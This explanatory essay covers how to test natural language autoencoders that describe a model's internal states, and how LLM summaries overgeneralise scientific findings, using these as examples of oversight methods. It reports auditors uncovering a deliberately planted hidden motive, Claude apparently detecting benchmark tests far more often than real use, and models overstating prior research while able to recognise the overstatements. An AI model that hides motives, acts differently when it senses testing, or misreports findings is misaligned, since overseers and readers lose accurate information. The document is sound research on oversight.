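A judge can answer many questions from the topic alone. To test for more specific information, Lek and colleagues paired each text with a very similar one and wrote a question whose answer differed between the two. For example, "Who lent the book?" has a different answer for "Alice lent Bob a book" than for "Bob lent Alice a book." A description that mentions only the loan of a book fits both texts.

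They scored how much better the judge did with the right description than with the description of the similar text:

separation = log (probability of the right answer with the text's own description ÷ probability with the other text's description)

The separation is zero if the descriptions are interchangeable. Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs and tracked the separation through training, using 658 pairs of texts. It was between 0.6 and 1.1 after the initial training on summaries and later rose to between 1.2 and 2.4, so the descriptions became more specific.

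Most of the separation came from the other text's description pointing to the wrong answer. This is partly because the judge, without any description, gave each of the two answers a probability of about one half. The right description could therefore add at most log 2, or 0.69, to the log probability of the right answer, while a wrong one could subtract any amount. Late in training, the right description actually added between 0.31 and 0.49, which corresponds to a typical probability of 68 to 82 per cent for the right answer. On an easier test with descriptions from the same three NLAs, the judge picked the true continuation 96 to 98 per cent of the time. An overseer who used only the easier test would greatly overestimate how much detail the descriptions preserve.

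### Does better rebuilding bring more invention?

In these three NLAs, the descriptions got worse as rebuilding improved. The correlation between the rebuilding score and an index of unsupported claims and writing faults was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Both quantities rose during training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one caused the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate of invention in their NLAs for Claude, but they used different models and a different judge.

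Lek and colleagues point out that the training rewards any wording that helps to rebuild the activation, whether or not it is true, and that it fails to reward some true information. Suppose the wind is equally likely to come from the north, south, east or west. "East or west" rules out half the possibilities, but it doesn't help a reconstructor that has to make a single guess, because east and west winds average to no wind, just as all four do.

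In the alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a blurred version of the activation and has to remove the blur. If the blurred version suggests a wind from somewhere in the northeast, the description "east or west" settles that the wind is from the east, so the description now earns credit. This reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84 to 72 per cent for Qwen, from 78 to 61 for Gemma and from 81 to 73 for Apertus. Accuracy on the classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point. Descriptions can therefore be just as useful with fewer invented claims, although most of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

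### Unsupported claims may still describe the state

A claim about a model's internal state may be true even if the text doesn't support it, because a model can represent things that aren't in the text so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's descriptions at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, although the word had not yet appeared. Anyone checking the descriptions against the text would have marked the rabbit as made up.

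The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They added the difference between the two activations to the model's state. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or a rhyme for it, so the rabbit was probably part of a real plan.

Lek and colleagues' support judge ignored claims about future text and hidden reasoning, so their figures of 76 to 93 per cent cover only claims about the text itself. Support in the text also doesn't prove that a claim is true of the activation, because the verbaliser is a complete language model and its output can include correct guesses about the text that aren't encoded in the activation.

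Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rebuilding an activation from its description cannot establish what the state does. They imagine a state described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the state from the part about "sorry" alone. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing that part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

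They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The experiment could have shown that the researchers were wrong about the feature's role.

The couplet experiment seems to answer this objection, because changing a word in the description changed what the model wrote. Šekrst and Geld reply that the evidence then comes from the model's behaviour, not from the rebuilding score. They are right, but NLAs are still useful for suggesting what to test. Anthropic reports that automated auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data found a deliberately misaligned model's hidden motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors without an NLA.

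In that test, researchers could recognise the right answer because they had planted the motive. With an ordinary model, there may be no way to check the answer. For example, NLA descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being tested during 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark, but during less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks this difference, but it might be a belief about being tested or a response to the format of benchmark questions.

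One proposal is for developers to list claims that identify a state separately from claims about what that state does, and to treat the second kind as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. Developers should also report how often the descriptions are wrong about things people can check, though the error rate may be higher for claims that people can't check.

### Machine summaries of science

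When a language model summarises a scientific paper, people can read both the source claim and the paraphrase. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, used this to test whether summaries claim more than the original. They collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from ten models, and looked for conclusions of three kinds:

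- general statements about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", where the study described particular people or gave a quantity
- statements in the present tense, where the study reported what happened in the past
- recommendations, where the study only described a result.

One study found that certain doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

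The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion of any of these kinds. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves contained one.

| Model | After a simple request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models tested this way, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Minimising the randomness of the output lowered the odds by 76 per cent. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions.

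Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of full medical articles with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries, which didn't differ significantly from the articles. But the experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often.

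The test detects changes in wording, and these vary in importance. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening the conclusion, and so does leaving out the doses and the 26 weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't assess whether the broader claims were justified. Suppose someone at the harbour writes, "On the ten mornings I measured, the wind rose after nine", and a model shortens this to "The wind rises after nine." If the pattern is general, the summary is closer to the whole truth about the harbour than the original was. But it isn't what the observer claimed, and a sailor who reads the summary can't tell that it rests on ten mornings.

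### A related fault in current models

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) used a different experiment and found a related fault in six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zyskind asked the models whether anyone had already studied certain research questions, then checked how much of each question was covered by the papers the models cited.

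For 40 questions taken from newly accepted papers, the models claimed 43 times that an earlier paper answered a question completely or almost completely, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When Zyskind asked them to check the papers separately, with the full text where it was available, they rejected 31 of the 34. In a larger test with questions adapted from published papers, three of the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

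The models could recognise most of their own exaggerations. When asked for a yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged that 98 per cent of the 40 questions had not been studied, but it made this clear in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers. Assembling the answer from its separate judgement and its checks of the papers raised this figure to 95 per cent. Just telling the six models to state their judgement first helped much less, raising the average from 52 to 63 per cent when they all had the same papers. Asking for accuracy also failed when Peters and Chin-Yee tried it. These results suggest that an overseer should have each claim checked separately against its source instead of asking for a more careful summary.

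A model that checks claims may have the same faults as the model that wrote them. *Generics in science communication* reports that language models rated scientific conclusions, including unqualified general statements, higher than laypeople or experts did. The higher ratings may sometimes have been right, since the models often cited related findings. But a model that rates broad claims too highly will miss the overgeneralisation it is supposed to detect, so people should check a sample of its verdicts.

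### Which tests work without a readable original

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | Does it work if people cannot read the source claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking each claim against the source | Invented and contradicted details | Omissions | No, except for claims about something else people can read, such as the system's input |
| Comparing the breadth of the conclusions | Lost limits and added advice | Errors that leave the breadth unchanged | No |
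| Rebuilding the internal state | Lost information | False claims that still point to the right state | Yes |
| Comparing with a near match | Descriptions too vague to tell similar cases apart | False details that don't affect the question | Yes, if people know how the two cases differ |
| Editing the description and observing the system | False claims about what a state does | Effects that nobody thought to look for | Yes, if engineers can alter the state |

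An overseer could use the last three tests on a weather model. Suppose engineers built an NLA for one, and the NLA described a state as "cyclone moving west". They could compare this with the description of a similar cyclone moving north. They could also change "west" to "north", rebuild the state and see whether the predicted track turned north. The track might turn only because the edit pushed the model towards a northern track, as a new instruction would. The engineers should therefore also remove the part of the state that supposedly represents the direction, and see whether the model can no longer predict where the cyclone is going.

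All of this relies on people knowing to ask about direction. If two states differ only in something that has no human name, nobody can write a question to tell them apart. The rebuilding test can still reveal the problem, because the reconstructor cannot recover both states if they get the same description, just as nobody can recover both English sentences about the finger from the French one. The overseer then knows that the paraphrase has lost a distinction, even though she can't say what it is.
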